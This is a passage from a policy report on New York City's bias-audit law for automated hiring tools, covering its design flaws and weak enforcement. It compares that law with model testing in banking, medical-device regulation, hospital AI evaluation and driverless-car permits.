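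Auditors may also pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the screener's other customers advance 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women, while one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.91, but that employer's own ratio is 0.4. Gerchick and colleagues could rarely tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They found that several large companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of HireVue tools with identical figures, and thought the figures probably came from the same analysis.

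Many reports contained mistakes or gaps. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was higher than 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. In 86%, the researchers couldn't find the legally required date when the employer first used the tool. They found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool. Employers or auditors sometimes replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

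Some companies nevertheless advertised the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

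Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger protection against discrimination. The team published its data and code, so people who distrust the conclusions can check the figures.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* how the state auditors interviewed officials, read internal records and made test complaints to the city's telephone line. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DLA Piper's account gives the same main findings.

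The state auditors rechecked the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data they used, and whether employers had posted the results properly. One company can have several problems, so the 17 may not involve 17 companies.

All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the department read published audits, but not how many employers should have posted one and didn't.

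The department mainly waited for complaints, which didn't reach it reliably. When state auditors made test calls about hiring tools, 75% were misdirected. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department received two genuine complaints in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an article written with AI assistance.

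In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep to "an education-first approach". The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, since most complaints may never have reached the department and applicants often can't tell that software has treated them unfairly. The commissioner also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025).

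Lack of money was only part of the problem. The department had a workbook for investigations and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when it judged the 32 companies. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report that the department is allowed to act on its own initiative but rarely does. The review of companies taken from published research suggests that Timko and Schmidt are right.

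### What was infeasible and what was badly designed

The law's problems have different causes, and only some of them come from asking employers to do something they can't:

| Problem | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Design | Cover every tool that scores, ranks or rejects applicants |
| Applicants don't state their race or sex | Feasibility | Report how these applicants fared and calculate bounds |
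| Audits use pooled records | Feasibility for small employers; design for large ones | State where the records came from and give each large employer's own figures |
| No result requires action | Design | Require an investigation after a poor result |
| The city keeps no register of audits | Design | Make employers file each audit before using the tool |
| The city seldom checks | Design, and the department's lack of capacity | Pay for experts and inspect employers at random |

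Organisations can commission an audit, since 31 in Gerchick and colleagues' collection posted one. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a list of applicants and outcomes, without access to the inside of the model, but some auditors told other researchers that they had trouble getting the data they needed. Explaining or repairing a poor ratio is harder and usually requires the vendor's help. The law places no duties on vendors, and many are outside the city and beyond its powers.

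Missing race and sex data is the hardest obstacle to overcome. An employer can ask applicants for this information but can't expect everyone to answer, especially people who fear that the answer will count against them. Reporting upper and lower bounds on the impact ratio would keep an employer from presenting a very uncertain figure as a precise one, but it wouldn't supply the missing data.

Pooling is sometimes reasonable. The small employer in the earlier example gets 48 payroll applications a year. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the sample, but a single applicant in a sample of 48 is just over 2%, so one decision could determine the ratio for a whole group. An employer this small needs other employers' records. A company with thousands of applicants can't justify pooling on these grounds.

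Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Employers can still comply, because they can measure and publish a ratio without knowing what counts as good, but they can also publish a ratio of 0.5 every year and keep using the same tool.

The four-fifths rule should not become a pass mark for every ratio, though. An audit with many small groups can easily contain one low ratio by chance, and more than half of the published audits would have failed. A better rule would require the employer to investigate when a ratio is below 0.8 and the group is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The employer and the vendor would then have to report what they found and changed.

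Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations. Audits would be kept in a public collection, in a standard machine-readable format, with old versions preserved. Auditors would cover more characteristics, such as age, disability and pregnancy, and get deeper access to the tools. They would also measure disparities across the whole range of scores, so that readers could see the disparity at the cut-off an employer actually uses. Published guidelines would specify when an auditor may draw a conclusion such as "passed". Employers would have to register a compliant audit before using a tool and name the people responsible for acting on it. The researchers acknowledge that many of these changes would be hard to introduce and that all ten together would probably not be enough.

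### What the city has done since

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and partly accepted another. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first argument is weak, because the department had declined to do work that could produce such evidence.

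The department has since become more active in general. Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in 2026. He has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and has shown an early interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine set out a strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

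Local Law 144 doesn't seem to have been an early priority. In March 2026, Levine told the Council about the department's 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year, and its work on hotel fees, debt collectors and delivery apps. His *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) does not mention the hiring law.

A City Council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). The portal would help keep complaints from getting lost. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose fines.

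A larger package, announced in September, would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation, as Gioino (2026) reports in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. Systems could then fail, which the hiring law does not provide for, but somebody would have to define what counts as passing. The Council held a hearing on AI on 5 October. One measure that has become law, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees and leaves Local Law 144 unchanged.

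State law may have more effect on what employers do with a poor result. New York State has amended its human rights law, and according to JD Supra, an employer whose practice has a discriminatory effect may now have to show that the practice is necessary for the business and that no less discriminatory one would serve. An employer that published a ratio of 0.5 and kept the tool would find that harder to show. The amendment gives employers a better reason to fix their tools, but it also gives those with poor results another reason not to publish them.

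### What a fair trial would need

The published audits can't show whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, and the law's poor record doesn't mean a better one would fail. A fair test of mandatory audits would start by establishing which employers the law covers. Every employer above a certain size could file a short annual return that lists its hiring tools or declares that it has none. Failing to file would then be a violation, and inspectors could check whether a declaration was true. This would remove most of the null compliance.

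The trial would also need a comparison group. The city could randomly choose which employers start audits a year early, and collect the same confidential data from the others in the meantime. Suppose half of the employers without audits had a ratio clearly below 0.8, and the law reduced that share to 35%. With about 170 employers in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more employers, because those with the same vendor would have to be in the same group. Otherwise a vendor that improved its screener for audited employers would also improve it for the unaudited ones.

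Researchers would have to measure more than the impact ratio, which an employer can improve without treating anyone better. If the employer lowered its cut-off until the screener advanced 95% of men and 95% of women, the ratio would be 1, but recruiters could still reject most of the women. The trial should follow applicants to the final hiring decision. It should also record which employers stop using their tools, since the recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

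Finally, a fair tool can still be bad at choosing applicants. A screener that scored applicants at random would usually have an excellent impact ratio, but it would reject good payroll clerks as often as poor ones. If the researchers measured only fairness, they would count that screener as a success, so they should also have people who know the jobs read a sample of the rejected résumés.

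## What makes testing rules work in banking, medicine and transport

New York's employers have to arrange tests of software they bought, but there is no pass mark and the regulator seldom checks. Banks and hospitals also depend on products that other firms built. In both sectors, the supplier is supposed to show that its product works for a stated purpose, and the buyer is supposed to monitor how it performs on its own customers or patients. One company can build and run a whole driverless car system, but driverless cars still show how a regulator can allow a product into use gradually and withdraw it.

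### How banks check their models

Banks use models, mostly statistical formulas rather than AI, to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. For fifteen years, the main American text on controlling errors in these models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

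Under the 2011 guidance, a bank starts with an inventory of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired, whereas New York City keeps no such list of hiring tools. The bank's inventory records each model's purpose, limits on its use, who is responsible for it and the date of its last validation.

People who neither built nor use the model then validate it. They usually work for the same bank, but they should have no stake in the result. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", which they thought depended on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a bank can base validators' pay on the quality of their reviews. The staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model. If validation finds serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or use it only under tight limits, until the faults are fixed.

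Validators examine the model's design and data, and check that it still works as conditions change. They also compare its predictions with what happened, which bankers call *back-testing*. Suppose a model puts the chance of losing more than $10 million in a day at 1%. Over 250 trading days, a loss that large should happen two or three times. If it happens ten times, the model is almost certainly wrong. If the 1% estimate were right and each day's result were independent of the others, that many large losses would occur in fewer than one year in a thousand.

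The regulators also asked banks to study *overrides*, cases where staff ignore or change a model's output. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

The guidance set no pass mark. Each bank chose its own limits for error and reviewed each model at least once a year.

### Testing a vendor's model from the outside

Banks often can't see a vendor's code, but the 2011 guidance still expected them to validate their own use of the product. A regional bank buying a credit-scoring model, for example, would ask the vendor for test results, known limitations and a description of the borrowers in the training data. It needs the description because a model trained on office workers in big cities may score farmers inaccurately.

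Next, the bank changes one input at a time and watches the output, a method called *sensitivity analysis*. If a 1% rise in income doubles an applicant's predicted chance of default, the model is probably unstable. The bank also compares the model's scores with those of another model or with credit bureau data, and investigates large differences.

Finally, the bank waits for its own results and compares them with the model's predictions. If the model predicts that 3% of 1,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects about 30 defaults. Chance alone would rarely produce 50, but a recession might, so the bank has to find the cause before it blames the vendor.

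The small employer could copy most of this. It could add a year of payroll experience to a résumé and see whether the score rises, or compare the screener's ranking with another product's. The last step is harder because the employer learns how the clerks it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Banks also don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid a loan, but they can at least count defaults among their borrowers, while managers may disagree about who is a good clerk.

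Britain's equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks. The principles took effect in May 2024 for firms with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. Each firm makes a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. When a firm buys a model from a vendor, its board remains responsible for the risk, and the firm must make sure the model has passed validation to the firm's own standards.

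The PRA also lets a subsidiary rely on its parent company's validation if the subsidiary shows that the parent's standards are good enough, verifies that the data and assumptions suit its own use, and makes sure that the validation was rigorous enough for the risk to the subsidiary. A similar rule could set conditions for the vendor of the résumé screener to rely on a model developer's tests, though a parent has more reason to help its subsidiary than an AI company has to help a small customer.

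### Where bank supervision stands now

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge, validation and checks on vendors' products, but drops the yearly review. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for not following it, but regulators can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

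The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A loan assistant built on a general-purpose model is therefore outside the best-known American testing regime for models, though a bank's ordinary risk controls still apply. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the change, the OCC promised to issue a request for information on how banks use AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the regulator's view that advanced AI poses "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving".

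A framework for bank examiners, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), followed in November. Its title is the federal government's new term for AI. Examiners can begin with what a bank allows a system to do, and consider how much harm a failure could cause. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no expectations for banks.

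Before the new framework came out, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have useful tools for AI. Those tools are of limited use if examiners hesitate to criticise a bank. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

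Neither version of the American guidance contains figures on how many faults validators find or how much money their work saves. The guidance's long use shows that large banks can organise this kind of testing, but a measured fall in losses would be stronger evidence that it works.

### What device makers have to show

In the United States, a company selling software that diagnoses or treats patients usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It has to state the product's intended use, such as spotting signs of a stroke on brain scans from adults. The evidence it needs depends on the product's risk. For most moderate-risk devices, the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. For the riskiest devices, it needs scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness,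 usually including clinical studies. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route.

Software changes more often than a hip implant, so since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and what could go wrong. The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain it every year. Its plan could require each new version to detect at least 92% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans, with no large drop for any age group. A version that passed could go on sale without a new application. The plan wouldn't cover a version that also detected tumours, because that would be a new use.

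A hospital has fewer duties than a device's manufacturer. It must tell the FDA and the manufacturer about deaths that a device may have caused, normally within ten working days, and tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. A 2024 federal rule also required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Neither rule requires hospitals to test every tool on local patients. The FDA doesn't review some hospital software, such as billing and scheduling programs, because it isn't a medical device.

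### How many hospitals test

The federal government and the American Hospital Association ask hospitals about their *predictive AI*, software that estimates, for example, how likely a patient is to return after discharge. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals had such software connected to their patient records in 2024. Of these hospitals, the following shares tested it:

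| Check, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Testing of all or most models had become more common since 2023, when the figures were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. After subtracting the last column, only about 3% of hospitals knew they had tested no models for accuracy, and about 5% knew they had tested none for bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, and in many hospitals that person couldn't say whether anybody had checked for bias.

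A University of Minnesota study of the 2023 survey gives lower figures. It found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These are close to the 2023 shares for all or most models, so the two studies probably differ mainly in what they counted.

Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to test, as were those that didn't use the leading supplier of electronic records. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that testing was more common at hospitals that built their own tools or had higher profit margins. Healthcare Dive quotes the study's warning of a "growing digital divide". Buyers with little money may therefore depend most on the vendor's claims, as the employer without data scientists does.

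About half of the hospitals responded to the survey in 2024, though the researchers weighted the answers to allow for this. Hospitals reported on themselves, and the survey didn't establish whether their tests found faults or changed anything. Three-quarters named more than one group as accountable for evaluation. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where managers, risk staff and internal auditors each check models. But when several groups are accountable, each can also leave the work to the others.

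Local tests can find serious faults. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The system, which hundreds of hospitals were using, missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Michigan had researchers who could do this study, but many small hospitals don't have such researchers.

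### Driverless cars and the freeway ban

California issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has also expanded city by city. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Each step gave the company and regulators a chance to find problems while relatively few people were exposed to them.

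On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to the company's own analysis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes over that distance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

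The human figure is an estimate, because people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction about 74%, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference between the human rate and Waymo's. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. According to Quartz (2026), some analysts are concerned that the cars in the data kept to urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

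The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research group funded by car insurers, examined earlier data covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers classified the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

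On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It then paused driverless freeway trips across the country but kept driving on city streets.

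The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's analysis, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. California was able to act on a near miss in one setting without waiting for an injury or shutting down the whole service. AI regulators often couldn't do this. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses in the jurisdictions they studied, and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

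### The sectors compared

| Feature | Bank models (2011 guidance) | Medical devices and hospitals | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass criterion | Each bank sets error limits and compares predictions with outcomes | The FDA judges evidence for a stated use | No fixed crash rate; companies argue that their cars are safe |
| Independence | Separate staff inside the bank, with outside examiners | The FDA reviews the maker's evidence; hospitals check their own tools | Regulators grant permits; outsiders can study crash reports |
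| Access to the supplier | Vendor's documents and test results, often without code | The FDA sees much more than hospitals do | Waymo develops and operates the driving system |
| Monitoring after release | Regular reviews and back-testing | Makers follow up complaints; 58% of hospitals monitor all or most predictive models | Crashes per mile, if the company reveals its mileage |
| Incident reporting | Mainly inside the bank, up to the board | Makers and hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | Companies must report crashes |
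| Power to stop | Bank staff can restrict a model; regulators can act on unsafe practices | The FDA can order recalls; hospitals can stop using a tool | Regulators can suspend or narrow a permit |

### When the same features failed

Each feature in the table has also been present in cases that went badly. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached the American market by meeting the FDA's pass criterion, which was substantial equivalence to earlier devices. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after a British register of joint operations showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Such a comparison is only as reliable as the evidence on the earlier product, and the European code of practice has a similar weakness where it lets a developer skip some outside testing if its new model is as safe as an earlier one.

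JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in the 2012 "London Whale" affair, even though it had risk limits, internal reviewers and full access to its own model. Lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025) use the case as an example of traders changing a model to reduce the risk it reported. A US Senate investigation found that the trading unit had exceeded its limit and that the bank's reviewers had approved a new model that halved the reported risk. Access and separate reviewers didn't prevent the loss, because the reviewers let the unit change the measure meant to limit its risk.

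Monitoring can miss problems in conditions it doesn't cover. Waymo's comparison covers hundreds of millions of miles, but California couldn't have learned from it about the risk in freeway construction zones, which it leaves out. Incident reports can mislead because companies must report crashes involving driverless cars but not the distance the cars travel. Ten crashes could be an excellent record over 50 million miles but a terrible one over 50,000. Waymo is the only company that volunteers its mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of the others.

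Reports can also be false. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash.

The power to stop a product's use does little good if the regulator doesn't use it in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fault, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The regulator let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

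These cases can't show how much each feature contributes, but they suggest that the features depend on one another. Crash reports need to be paired with mileage data, reviewers need the power to refuse a change, and a regulator that can order a halt needs honest information and the will to use that power. A law that copies only one feature, as New York City's hiring law did with independent auditors, will probably do less than the regime that feature came from.

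### What doesn't transfer to general-purpose models

A medical device has a fixed intended use, so its maker can choose tests to match. A general-purpose model doesn't have one, so no test can show that it is fit for everything its customers will do with it. The vendor of the résumé screener can partly solve this problem by limiting the product to certain jobs and countries, and the OCC's examiners would also start with those limits. An employer that pastes résumés into a chatbot has no such limits unless it sets them itself.

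The older sectors also count outcomes that are hard to dispute, such as a borrower defaulting or a car hitting a cyclist. But when a screener rejects a good clerk, the mistake doesn't show up in the employer's records. The employer has to read rejected résumés to find such mistakes, and it can choose not to.

Banks have another reason to check their models, since a bad one can cost them money. According to the 2011 guidance, the bank as a whole bears the risk. Waymo likewise loses customers and expensive vehicles when its cars crash. When a hiring screener rejects good applicants, the applicants bear most of the harm, and the employer may never notice what it lost. Testing rules for hiring therefore have to rely more on inspections and penalties than rules for banks do.

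Regulators also know which banks, device makers and robotaxi companies they supervise, because these firms need permission to operate, whereas employers don't need a licence to screen applicants. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the public bodies involved in governing AI had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that duties tend to fall on firms these bodies already reached. A bank that buys the screener has an examiner who can ask about it, but the employer with 600 staff probably won't have one unless legislators create the role.

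Waymo's record provides even less evidence about how to divide duties between firms, because Waymo is both developer and operator. It can find a fault on the road, change the software and update every car, whereas the employer depends on the vendor, and perhaps the model developer, to repair the screener.

Change plans could transfer to the screener, but its vendor could make a credible one only if the model developer kept the old model version available until the vendor had tested the new one. The maker of the stroke software decides when its product changes, whereas a model developer can change the screener overnight. The EU's AI Act already has a version of change plans for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Under the Act, changes to these systems that the developer planned and assessed before launch don't count as substantial modifications.
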